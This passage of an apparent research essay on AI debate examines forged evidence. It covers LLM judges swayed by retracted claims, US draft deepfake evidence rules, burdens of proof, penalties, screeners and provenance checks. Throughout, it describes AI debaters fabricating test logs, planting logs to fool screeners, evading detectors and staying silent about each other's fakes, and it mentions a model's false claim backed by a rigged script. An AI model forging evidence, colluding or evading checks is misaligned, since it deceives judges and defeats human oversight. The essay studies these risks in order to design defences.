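Some models that failed this strict test had partly recovered. On the harder question set, Qwen2.5-14B gave the user's wrong answer an average probability of 8% without pressure, 96% under pressure and 36% after the instruction to ignore it. On the easier set, the probability after the instruction was 11%. Insisting on the wrong answer also had a larger remaining effect than merely mentioning it, so a forged log that is only mentioned may do less harm than one that a debater keeps pressing.

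A false statement can still influence a model after a plain correction. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave models a statement that a meeting was on Thursday, followed by a correction to Monday. The control text said instead that a dinner was on Thursday, so "Thursday" appeared in both. In eight of nine models, the corrected statement raised the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" by a factor of roughly 2 to 10 compared with the control. A model can show this effect and still answer "Monday", but an effect of that size could decide the verdict in a close debate.

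These models had at most 70 billion parameters, and several are years old. The evidence on larger commercial models is more mixed. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave model judges an irrelevant score that had supposedly come from an earlier judge. In one test with GPT-4.1, low earlier scores lowered the model's own scores by 0.43 on a five-point scale, and by 0.46 when it was told to disregard them. But a warning did help when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into categories. A wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning and made no difference on average with it.

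A specific warning may work better than a general one. The judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had texts to check and an incomplete record about them. Relying on the record, they overlooked faults they had caught from the texts alone. When the researchers made the record less authoritative or warned that it was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of those faults again, but they also raised false alarms again. The experiment used only 24 pairs of texts, and its judges had the evidence against the record in front of them, whereas a debate judge told that a log is forged often has no other evidence to check.

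### Dropping too much

A model judge can also overreact to a retraction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and every model chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they stayed with B only 46.7% of the time.

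Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less. The models often seem to have treated the loss of one reason for B as a reason against B.

An honest debater could lose this way. Suppose it relies on a log from an outside laboratory, and someone later shows that the laboratory made it up. The debater may have three other good exhibits, but a judge that behaves like these models could reject the whole case. An opponent who knew this would look for the weakest exhibit in a strong case and attack only that one. If the debater itself forged the log, the judge has reason to think worse of its case, but should still consider any evidence that someone else has confirmed.

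### Restarting the judge

In Shnaidman's experiment, deleting the conversation restored the original behaviour in all 14 combinations. This was almost certain to happen, because the model then saw nearly the same text as it would have without the pressure. That is also why deletion is attractive, since it doesn't rely on the model's ability to ignore anything.

Partial deletion was much less effective. In the five combinations where the pressure had the largest lasting effect, the wrong answer was still 46 percentage points more probable after an instruction to ignore the pressure. Removing the most insistent turn reduced this only to 41 points, and removing the two most insistent turns reduced it to 28. The effect disappeared only when all the pressure was removed. For a forged log, this suggests removing every speech that relies on the log as well as the log itself. *False Belief Dissemination,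 Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) similarly found, in an experiment with groups of AI agents, that withdrawing an agent that had been spreading a fabricated claim barely changed acceptance of the claim when its articles and the other agents' memories were left in place.

The judge must also reread the edited transcript from the beginning. Developers often save a model's internal computations on text it has already read to avoid repeating them. Ding found that in six of nine models, the corrected statement still influenced the answer after the answer's access to it was blocked, because the model's processing of the later text had already incorporated it. Hiding the log from a judge while reusing the judge's saved computations could fail for the same reason.

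Editing is difficult when arguments are intertwined, and whoever does it could favour one side. A simpler method is to return to the point just before the log appeared and let the debaters continue from there, though this discards any good arguments made since. Shnaidman also tried replacing the conversation with a neutral summary, which worked in 11 of 14 combinations. Adding trustworthy evidence and leaving the conversation intact raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, but the researcher built that evidence from the answer key, which a debate judge does not have.

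A restarted judge does not know that one debater has forged evidence. This does no harm in the simple log example, because a judge who sees no log also puts the chance of safety at about 17%. But in a debate with several exhibits, the new judge may trust the forger's other exhibits too much. The screener could recheck all of them before the restart, and the forger could be penalized outside the debate, where the penalty would not affect how the judge reads the arguments.

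Restarting a model requires only more computation, whereas replacing a human judge takes another person's time. Developers can also run one copy of the judge with the exhibit and another without it to see whether the exhibit changed the verdict. Wistrich and colleagues could compare only groups of trial judges, so they could not tell which individuals the information had swayed.

Debate is mainly a training method, and restarting the judge clears only what it has read. If a debater wins with the forged log and someone discovers the forgery a week later, training has already rewarded the debater for it, and a new verdict does not reverse that. Developers would have to withhold the reward until someone had checked the exhibits, or go back to a version of the debater saved before the debate.

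## Who should have to prove that an exhibit is genuine, and how?

People are poor at recognising forgeries by inspection, so other proof is needed. US courts require very little from the side offering an exhibit. A draft amendment, Rule 901(c), would require more, but only after the opponent had given the trial judge specific evidence of AI fabrication. Making the opponent produce evidence first suits courts, because few trial judges have faced such disputes and each side has ways to investigate the other's evidence. It suits AI debate less well, because the opponent may be unable to access an exhibit's source. In a debate, the debater who offers an exhibit should usually have to prove that it is genuine, and the debate should rely where possible on checks that neither debater controls.

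### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Under the draft, which Furman reproduces in full, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Once the party has done so, the exhibit is admissible only if the proponent shows the trial judge that it is more likely than not authentic. One sentence in Furman's summary mistakenly assigns this second burden to the opponent. The draft's text and the meeting agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) both put it on the proponent.

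Suppose the injured person's lawyer says that the manufacturer used AI to write the test log. The lawyer would need evidence about this particular log, such as a draft of it in a chatbot conversation on a manager's computer, and not just the fact that AI can write logs. The manufacturer would then have to persuade the trial judge that the log is real. Testimony from the engineer who ran the test would satisfy Rule 901(a), but the committee's note warns that this will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a witness may honestly mistake a fake log for a real one. A backup of the log made before the accident would be better evidence.

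The first step uses the same low standard as ordinary authentication, so the evidence about one log can support both a finding that it is genuine and a finding that it is fake. The present rule can let jurors see a log with a 30% chance of being genuine, but under the draft a supported challenge would keep it out. A log with a 60% chance of being genuine would survive the challenge, and the jury could still decide that it was fake.

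The draft also covers items that normally need no outside proof of authenticity, such as newspapers. It requires the opponent to give notice before trial, so that the proponent has time to respond and the judge can settle the matter before the jury arrives.

### Why the opponent goes first

The committee does not want to make every party that offers a video prove that the video is not a deepfake. Such proof can be expensive. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), written for court administrators, puts the cost of a digital forensic expert at a few hundred dollars for hourly advice to several thousand for a project. There are also too few forensic analysts to do the work, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* that if every disputed voicemail or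 screenshot needed an investigation, courts could become extremely slow, and parties who could not afford experts would suffer most.

The other reason is the liar's dividend, the advantage a party gains by calling genuine evidence fake, which grows as jurors hear more about deepfakes. If a bare accusation also forced the proponent to pay for an expert, a party could use accusations to wear down a poorer opponent.

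The draft deals with accusations against particular exhibits. In its note, the committee relies on courts' existing powers to handle the broader suggestion that no recording can be trusted. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because nobody had tried to connect it to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, and the court reversed the judgment.

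In *State v. Amyda*, decided on October 9, 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court rejected an unsupported claim that a video was fake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) recounts that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the recording device and could not establish the video's digital history. The defence argued that AI can now produce convincing fakes, and that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how they were recorded.

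The court held that the woman's testimony was sufficient. Iowa's rule has the same wording as Rule 901(a), and Hruska (2026) notes that it does not place a high burden on proponents. The defence also invoked a rule that excludes copies when there is genuine doubt about the original's authenticity. The defence cited widely publicised deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court would not treat speculation as genuine doubt.

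Canadian courts have taken a similar approach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The Council also advises judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence rather than dismiss them out of hand.

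The prosecution in *Amyda* had both the video and a witness who knew the room and the tattoo independently and could say that the recording matched them. Such a witness is rarely available for a debater's log, so the reasons for rejecting a bare challenge in that case are weaker in a debate.

### Other ways to divide the burden

The draft is a compromise between stricter and looser tests for a challenge. In 2024 the retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the professor Maura Grossman proposed a version under which the opponent had to show that an exhibit was more likely than not fabricated or altered. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that the committee rejected it because the burden on the opponent was too high. Under the proposal's second step, the proponent could still use an exhibit that had been shown to be probably fake if its value as evidence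 outweighed its prejudicial effect. This was also odd, because a probable fake has little value as evidence unless one assumes that it is genuine.

Wang and colleagues, whose participants could not tell authentic items from AI-generated ones, want to make the first step easier for the opponent. Legal Theory Blog reports that the opponent would only have to give a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI generated or materially altered the exhibit. The proponent would then have to meet the same preponderance standard as in the committee's draft. Trial judges would routinely consider technical screening, the exhibit's origin, records of who had held it, and expert help, but would not treat any one of these as decisive.

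| Design | What the opponent must show first | When the jury may then see the exhibit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), in force now | Nothing | If jurors could reasonably find it genuine |
| Grimm and Grossman | It is more likely than not fabricated or altered | If its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | A reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it | If the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic |
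| Wang and colleagues | A specific, articulable basis for suspecting AI | If the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic |

The difference between the last two rows matters most to an opponent without access to the source. If the proponent cannot explain how it obtained a log, that is a specific reason for suspicion, but it may not be enough to conclude that AI wrote the log.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposes that trial judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic, because she argues that jurors cannot reliably detect deepfakes. She told Law360 that the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand". Legal training gave participants no advantage in Wang and colleagues' study, so a trial judge is probably no better than a juror at spotting a fake by watching it. This weakens Delfino's argument in one respect, but a judge can hear from experts while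 the jury is out of the room, demand the original file, and keep a vivid forgery from reaching the jurors. In a debate, a screener could do the same if it had tools or access that the judge lacked, but a second model that only reread the log would add little.

### Whether US courts will adopt the draft

The draft is not close to becoming law. The agenda for the committee's May 2026 meeting describes it as prepared but not approved. The committee has seen few examples of courts facing possible deepfakes, and a rule takes about three years to enact, so it prefers to hold the draft in reserve.

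Committee members had wanted better information about this. At a November 2025 meeting, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*, Furman suggested a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm. Of the 931 judges surveyed, 15 (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake issue, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

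The survey could count only the problems that judges knew about. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one that almost escaped notice. A confidential informant gave the US government a fabricated recording, which led to the indictment of a person in Texas. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why, and the docket contains no ruling on authenticity. The facts emerged in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice, and they reached the rules committee because one judge mentioned them in a survey response. Nobody has established that generative AI made the recording. But if a fabrication can lead to an indictment and leave no ruling on its authenticity, a low number of reported disputes is weak evidence that fabrications are rare.

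After the May meeting, Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reported that the committee had agreed to a long delay and would organise a symposium of litigators and technology experts. The judiciary's proposed amendments, published in August, included Rule 104 but nothing on deepfakes, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The symposium, planned for October, was to consider whether courts need the AI rules at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the lawyers' lobby group LCJ. That month, OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot AI-generated evidence, and Meta also warned of the challenge.

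By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles include the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI. If the committee shelves the draft, federal courts will keep the low standard in Rule 901(a) and handle accusations case by case, much as Iowa did. Some experts would be content with that. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, argued in 2020 that courts already had enough tools to deal with deepfakes, and according to Starling Lab's summary of one of her talks (2026), she still thinks so.

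### When the opponent cannot reach the source

Draft Rule 901(c) works best when an opponent with a sound objection can find evidence for it. In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyer can demand the manufacturer's records and question the engineer under oath. In the debates about hidden stories, both debaters had the story. But if only one debater has ever had access to a log, an opponent that rightly suspects a forgery may only be able to argue that debaters often forge logs. A court would reject that as the same kind of general claim that failed in *Amyda*.

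In a debate, the general claim may be well founded. In the earlier example, where half of the debaters without a genuine log forge one, 40% of the logs the judge sees are fake. If all of those debaters forge one, 57% are fake, and that background rate alone would support finding every log fabricated. A court can set the background rate aside because it has reason to think fakes are uncommon, but a debate judge has no such reason when training rewards debaters for winning.

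Who bears the burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove anything. If the opponent has to prove fabrication and cannot, the judge sees all 575 fakes in the earlier set of 2,000 debates. If the proponent has to prove genuineness and cannot, the judge loses all 850 genuine logs. Neither result is good, so the burden should fall on whichever debater can more easily obtain proof.

The debater that introduces an exhibit should usually have to prove that it is genuine, because that debater chose how to obtain it. If the exhibit is a test log, for example, the debater could have asked the testing service for a signed copy or had the test run on a machine that keeps its own records. The opponent cannot do either afterwards. A debater that knows it will have to prove this also has a reason to collect checkable evidence from the start. When both debaters have the source, as with a shared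 document, it is fair to ask the opponent to point out what is wrong.

Debate rules should also drop the draft's limit to generative AI. A debater can deceive without using AI to fabricate anything, for example by presenting a real log from an old release as the current one. And when the debaters are AI systems, showing that AI wrote an exhibit does little to prove that it is fake.

The general warning that logs can be fake is still useful, but it should come from the developers. They can estimate the forgery rate from past debates in which they checked the exhibits, and give the judge that figure once. An opponent that repeats the warning about each log adds no information and benefits from the liar's dividend. The debate's rules could therefore limit the opponent to reasons for doubt that are specific to the exhibit, as the court did in *Peterson*.

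### Challenges that cost nothing and fakes that nobody challenges

If challenging an exhibit carries no penalty, the judge learns nothing from a challenge, because the opponent will object to every exhibit that hurts its case. Courts limit these objections by requiring evidence for them. A debate could instead impose a penalty for each challenge, which would also let an opponent object when it has good grounds for suspicion but no access to the source.

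Suppose a win is worth one point, and the opponent can ask a screener to check a log. If the log is fake, the opponent gains a point. If it is genuine, the opponent loses a third of a point. A challenge is worthwhile only when the opponent thinks the log has more than a one-in-four chance of being fake. Raising the penalty to a full point would limit challenges to logs the opponent thinks are probably fake. Designers can therefore choose how suspicious the opponent must be before challenging, much as the committee and Wang and colleagues do with words. The penalty works only if the screener can tell whether the log is genuine, because otherwise there is no basis for awarding or deducting points.

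An opponent may also leave a fake exhibit unchallenged. It may not notice the fake, particularly if both debaters are copies of one model and are convinced by the same things. It may use its limited word count for other arguments. Or it may have forged an exhibit itself and avoid a challenge that could lead the screener to check both sides.

The danger that debaters will stay silent about each other's fakes grows if developers punish forgers outside the debate. Debate is normally zero-sum, so this silence cannot benefit both sides. But if exposed forgers lose extra points that nobody else receives, two forgers can both do better by keeping quiet. Giving those points to the opponent would make the game zero-sum again, but it would also increase the reward for speculative challenges. A simpler safeguard is for the screener to check some exhibits at random, whether or not anyone has objected.

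### Penalties for fabrication and for baseless challenges

Excluding a fake does little by itself to deter forgery, but courts can also dismiss the case. Judge Victoria Kolakowski did so in a California housing dispute after she noticed unnatural faces and voices in a video offered as evidence and found that it was a deepfake, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Evidence Submitted in California Court Leads to Case Dismissal* (2025). Heaton and colleagues point out that she caught it because its maker had used obsolete technology, and that later fakes will be less obvious.

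In the log example, a larger penalty greatly reduces the share of forgeries that the screener must catch. If the judge trusts every log that the screener has not caught, and a caught forger merely loses the debate, the screener must catch 82% of forgeries to make forging unprofitable. If the forger also loses one extra point, 40% is enough. An extra penalty of four points lowers the figure to 16%, and one of nine points lowers it to 8%. With the nine-point penalty, random checks on one log in twelve would deter forgery, provided that the checks never missed a fake and that training ran long enough for the debater to learn from a rare penalty.

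By the same arithmetic, with the four-point penalty, an honest debater does better to withhold a genuine log if the screener wrongly condemns more than 16% of genuine logs. A larger penalty lowers this limit too. A penalty can deter forgers without silencing honest debaters only if the screener condemns a larger share of fakes than of genuine logs. A judge who screens logs by whether they look real will not meet this condition if their impressions are as poor as those of Wang and colleagues' participants, and the penalty could then hurt honest debaters more than forgers.

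A debate could therefore use two standards of proof. Substantial doubt would be enough to exclude an exhibit or reduce its weight, while a penalty would require firm proof, such as a record showing that the debater itself wrote the log. A debater may also pass on a fake that somebody else made, as the prosecutors in Texas did. Giving it a smaller penalty than a forger would still encourage it to check its sources.

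Penalties for mistaken challenges should be smaller than those for forgery. A debater that forges a log knows it has done so, but an opponent without access to the source can reasonably suspect a genuine log. A heavy penalty would make it withhold well-founded suspicions. *Lee v. City of Troy* concerned a lawyer who had no basis at all for the accusation, which is worse than being mistaken. To treat baseless accusations differently from reasonable mistakes, the debate's rules could require the opponent to state the probability that a log is fake, and score that probability against the screener's result. Under a standard rule that penalises the square of the error, an opponent that believes there is a 30% chance the log is fake gets its best expected score by saying 30%. The score would have to count enough that the opponent would not accept a worse one to win the debate with a false accusation.

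### Going back to the source or repeating the test

All these schemes need a check that does not depend on either debater's word. The most direct check is for the screener to fetch the source instead of accepting the debater's copy. For example, the screener opens the web page that a debater quotes, or downloads a log directly from the test server.

A match proves only that the source contains the quoted words now, not that the source is right, how long the words have been there, or who put them there. A debater that can write to the server can plant a log and direct the screener to it, and one that can publish on the web can create a site for a made-up laboratory that vouches for the result. So the screener should prefer sources that the debater cannot alter, or archived copies older than the debate. A failed match may mean that the debater invented the quotation, or that someone has since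 edited or deleted the page.

Rerunning a test avoids most questions about the debater's old log, because the judge no longer needs it. In the log example, a pass in the screener's own run would make the judge 94% confident that the component is safe, the same as a log that was certain to be genuine.

But a rerun is weak evidence about whether the old log is real. If a forger correctly guesses that the component would pass, the rerun will match the forged log. And if a safe component passes the test only nine times in ten, one failed rerun does not prove that somebody forged an earlier pass. Some tests are too expensive or dangerous to repeat, and others depend on conditions that no longer exist, such as last month's traffic.

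The screener also needs its own copy of the test. The script behind GPT-5.6 Sol's false claim about an equation had the answer written into it, so rerunning it would only have produced the same answer. To catch this, the screener would have had to read the script or write a new one.

### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature can protect a log from the moment the testing service produces it. The service signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The screener can therefore check the log quickly and without the service's help.

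A signing service signs whatever its software gives it, so a signature does not prove that the test was a good one, or even that it took place. A debater who can send a made-up file to the signing program or steal the key can get a valid signature on a false log. In the running example, if a debater without a genuine log had a 1% chance of getting a valid signature on a fake, the log's likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to about 13.5. The judge's confidence would fall only from 94% to 93%, so even an imperfect signing system is valuable.

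If the service only signs individual logs, the debater can also run the test ten times and show only the one run that passed. The service can prevent this by numbering every run, or by including in each signed entry a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Removing a failure then leaves a break in the series, which the screener can detect only with access to the whole series.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is developing a similar system for photographs and video, in which content credentials travel with a file. They allow "good-faith actors" to verify a video cryptographically, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. Credentials help someone who wants to prove where a file came from, but do little to expose someone who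 leaves them off. A missing credential is informative only when an honest proponent would almost certainly have had one. Even a valid credential from a camera shows only that the camera recorded something, which could have been a screen playing a fake.

AI companies can help courts identify fakes by recording what their systems generate. According to Government Technology, Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, has suggested that they store a fingerprint of every image, so that a court could ask each company whether it generated a particular one. In a statement carried in BHRRC's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid*, OpenAI says it already has internal systems for determining whether a video came from its tools. A match would be strong evidence that an image is synthetic, but the lack of one would prove little, because the forger could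 have used another company's model or one running on a private computer.

That weakness matters less in a debate, where the developers know which models took part and can record everything they do. The software that runs a debater passes its commands to outside tools and returns their output, so it can keep a copy of both where the debater cannot alter them. The debater did not invent a log that matches a recorded response from the test program, but it probably invented one whose text first appears in its own writing. A debater could try to defeat this check by writing a false log to a file and then opening it, which would make the log appear as a tool's output, so the screener would have to trace the file back to whatever created it. The record also omits anything the debater obtained before recording began.

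Watermarks can help identify text that a model wrote. As Techdirt's *deepfakes* explained in August 2026, a language model usually has several plausible next words, and its developer can tilt the choice slightly toward a pattern that software can later detect. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text this way, and Google appears to do something similar with Gemini's. A watermark in what should be the raw output of a test program would be a strong sign of forgery. But a log consists largely of dates, version numbers and fixed phrases, which leave a model few word choices that could carry a pattern, so the screener can infer little from a missing watermark.

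Software that looks for signs of AI generation without relying on a watermark or record is even less dependable. Heaton and colleagues describe such detectors as brittle. Their accuracy is high on clean test data but collapses on fakes encountered in practice, and they need adjustment whenever new AI tools appear. A debater trained against a fixed detector could learn to evade it.

None of these checks can verify a sensor reading that was never recorded and that only the debater saw. If the debater bears the burden of proof, the judge excludes the reading, and an honest debater may be unable to use a true and important fact. If the judge admits it, the judge has to rely on the debater's word and an estimate of how often debaters in that position make things up.

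## Does checking relevance and genuineness separately protect the judge?

In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that designers of AI debate borrow from evidence law, because it also governs high-stakes arguments that people have to decide. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had already listed law among the fields that could contribute to AI safety research, but O'Keefe suggested two specific uses. Developers could train debaters not to make the kinds of argument that courts restrict, or a mediator could remove any argument that broke the rules before the judge saw it. The mediator is more useful when a log may be forged, because the judge would not have to disregard something it had already read.

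O'Keefe pointed out that US courts admit relevant evidence by default, and that many of the exceptions exist because fact-finders make mistakes. For example, the rules restrict using a person's character to prove what they did, and attacking witnesses for their religious beliefs. These restrictions amount to a list of arguments that mislead people, compiled over long experience.

One reader objected that the rules of evidence may have evolved to serve the legal system's purposes, and that the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that courts pursue most of their other aims in other ways. Time limits on lawsuits let disputes end, and the high standard of proof in criminal cases reflects a preference for punishing too few people over punishing too many. Some evidence rules make the truth harder to find, such as the privilege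 protecting what clients tell their lawyers, but courts interpret them narrowly for that reason.

Damaška makes a similar distinction in a comparative study of criminal procedure, separating admissibility rules designed to improve accuracy from rules that serve other ends. A debate could adopt only the first group, which includes the rules on genuineness. But even these rules exclude some useful evidence. The blog Planned Obsolescence notes that courts make people throw out evidence that would rationally change the probability of guilt, such as rumours about where a defendant was.

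The reply also answers only half of the objection. People can write rules to promote accuracy and still misjudge how jurors think. The drafters of the US rules assumed, without evidence, that jurors would ignore a document once they decided it was forged. Debate designers should therefore treat evidence law as a source of procedures to test.

### Five ways to handle the test log

A debate could handle the test log in at least five ways:

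1. *Relevance first.* The judge supposes that the log is genuine and decides whether it would then matter. If it would, the judge checks whether it is genuine.
2. *Genuineness first.* The judge checks where the log came from before considering what it would prove.
3. *Separate screening.* A screener checks the log, and the judge sees it only if it passes. This is O'Keefe's mediator applied to exhibits.
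4. *Labelling.* A screener checks the log, but the judge sees it either way, marked "verified" or "unverified".
5. *Joint weighing.* The judge reads everything and gives the log less weight the more doubtful it is, without any threshold.

Debate researchers have mostly favoured showing the judge everything. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters mix verified evidence into free-text arguments and that the judge decide based on the entire transcript. Mixing evidence into arguments makes separate screening harder, because removing a log also requires removing the sentences that rely on it. Designers could avoid this problem by making debaters submit their exhibits before the debate starts, much as draft Rule 901(c) requires notice before trial.

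*Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which one AI debater retrieves evidence from a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. If they cannot agree, a model judge weighs the whole debate and the evidence together with a score that covers both the factual consistency and the relevance of each side's arguments. A low score could mean that an argument is well supported but irrelevant, or relevant but unsupported, and the judge would need separate scores to tell which.

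### What asking about relevance first saves

Checking relevance first can save a lot of work. Suppose a debate has 100 exhibits, of which 30 are irrelevant and 40 are fake. Ruling on an exhibit's relevance takes a minute, and checking whether it is genuine takes an hour. Starting with relevance requires 100 rulings and 70 genuineness checks, which take about 72 hours, compared with 101 hours for 100 genuineness checks followed by 60 relevance rulings.

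Checking takes less time overall if it starts with the test that takes less time per exhibit removed. Here that is relevance, because a relevance ruling takes about three minutes per exhibit removed and a genuineness check takes two and a half hours. For quotations, it is faster to check genuineness first, because software can match them against a text in a fraction of a second.

But a relevance ruling removes few forgeries, because a forger has little reason to invent an irrelevant exhibit. If all 40 fakes are among the 70 relevant exhibits, removing the irrelevant ones raises the share of fakes from 40% to 57%. A judge who treats the log's relevance as evidence that it is genuine is therefore making a mistake.

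The judge also reads the log before checking whether it is genuine, so the log may still have some influence on the judge even if it turns out to be fake. Checking genuineness first helps only a little, because the judge usually has to read a log to check it. A judge who is leaning toward "safe" and has seen the word "passed" may also be more willing to accept the log as genuine.

### What a separate screener adds

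Most of the protection comes from having someone other than the judge do the checks. A screener can safely assume a log is genuine while deciding whether it is relevant, because any lingering influence from that assumption affects the screener and not the verdict. The screener can then discard irrelevant logs, check whether relevant ones are genuine, and keep vivid forgeries from reaching the judge.

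The screener also doesn't need to know which answer the log supports. Designers could give it the file's claimed origin and the test server's records, but hide the question and the result in the log. The screener would then have no reason to prefer one finding over another. This advantage is an inference from errors of judgement in other settings, since none of the debate experiments has tested a blind screener.

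A blind screener can't use the other evidence in the case, which can help to show whether the log is real. In the running example, where the forgery rate *f* is 0.5, a log has a 60% chance of being genuine. If other evidence raises the chance that the component is safe from 50% to 90%, the log's chance of being genuine rises to 84%, because most safe components have real logs. If other evidence instead lowers the chance that the component is safe to 10%, the log's chance of being genuine falls to 22%.

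A screener that reads the whole case can make the adjustment, but it may lead the judge to count the other evidence twice. If the screener reports "84% likely to be genuine", that figure already reflects the other evidence, and the judge counts that evidence again when combining the two. The screener should instead report how accurate its check is, for example that it misses one fake in five and never rejects a genuine log, so that the judge can count the other evidence only once.

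A genuineness check also doesn't catch misleading arguments, such as the rewritten speeches in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The four techniques shifted verdicts by an estimated 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, although the experiment was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. O'Keefe's mediator would screen arguments as well as exhibits, so it could in principle remove some of this manipulation. But it would have to decide what counts as a fallacy or needless jargon, which is much less clear-cut than whether a file came from a test server.

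### When "passed" is taken to mean "genuine"

The hypothetical set of 2,000 debates produced 1,425 logs, 850 genuine and 575 fake. Suppose a screener catches 80% of the fakes and never rejects a genuine log. It removes 460 fakes and passes the other 965 logs, including 115 fakes. Of the logs it passes, 820 concern safe components, so a passed log should make the judge about 85% confident that the component is safe. A judge who treats every passed log as genuine will be 94% confident, 9 points too high.

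The screener is still a large improvement, since a judge who trusted every log without it would be 31 points too confident. A judge who knows the screener's error rate can reach the right level of confidence even with the mediocre screener, but one who wrongly treats the screen as perfect needs a screener that catches about 98% of fakes to bring the error down to one point.

People seem to read too much into official screening. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe an experiment by Schweitzer and Saks in which participants assessed expert evidence inside or outside a trial. Those who believed the evidence had passed a trial judge's screening thought it was of higher quality and more persuasive, which Schweitzer and Saks call the *gatekeeper effect*. The experiment concerned scientific evidence rather than forgery, but a debate judge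 could easily make the same assumption about a log that a screener had let through.

US courts give trial judges this role for expert testimony. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision requires the trial judge to act as a "gatekeeper" and admit only testimony that is "not only relevant, but reliable". Hans and Saks point out that the trial judge is usually not a scientist and may be little better than the jury at deciding what is sound.

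They give the example of Cameron Todd Willingham, whose children died in a house fire in Texas. Arson experts testified that certain signs showed the fire was deliberate. Nobody had tested whether those signs could distinguish arson from an accident, but the court admitted the testimony, the jury accepted it, and Willingham was sentenced to death. A month after the conviction, a leading fire investigation organisation published a summary of tests showing that the signs could not distinguish the two. No court reconsidered the validity of the testimony before Texas executed Willingham in 2004.

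The arson testimony was genuine in that real experts gave it, but the check on its reliability failed. If a debate's screener checks only genuineness, the judge should therefore be told that nobody has assessed whether the test itself works. Otherwise the judge may take "passed" to mean that the evidence is both genuine and reliable.

### How labels affect other exhibits

Labelling lets the judge see exhibits that failed the check, but it can also change how the judge reads exhibits without a label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw half of the false headlines with a warning that fact-checkers disputed the story. The warnings slightly reduced belief in those headlines but slightly increased belief in the rest,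 both true and false. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% thought that someone had checked and verified the headline.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, which had 1,568 participants and used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" in red. Participants learned that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and that unchecked ones would carry no label. Without any labels, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were labeled, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the labeled ones and 36.2% of the unlabeled ones.

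Part of that rise was rational. The researchers had stamped 12 of the 16 false headlines, which left 16 true and 4 false ones unstamped, so readers had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more. Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a perfect reasoner would also trust them more. But this extra trust extends to every fake the checker missed.

For another group, the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE". The unstamped headlines were then an even mix of true and false, and the extra trust in them disappeared and slightly reversed. This suggests that a debate needs three labels: genuine, fake and not yet checked.

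In the log example, the judge learns much more when the screener uses the third label. Suppose a perfect screener has time to check only half of the logs. If it marks only the fakes, the judge should be 75% confident that the component is safe when a log has no mark. If it does the same checks but also marks the logs it finds genuine, the judge can be 94% confident when a log is marked genuine and 63% confident when it is unchecked.

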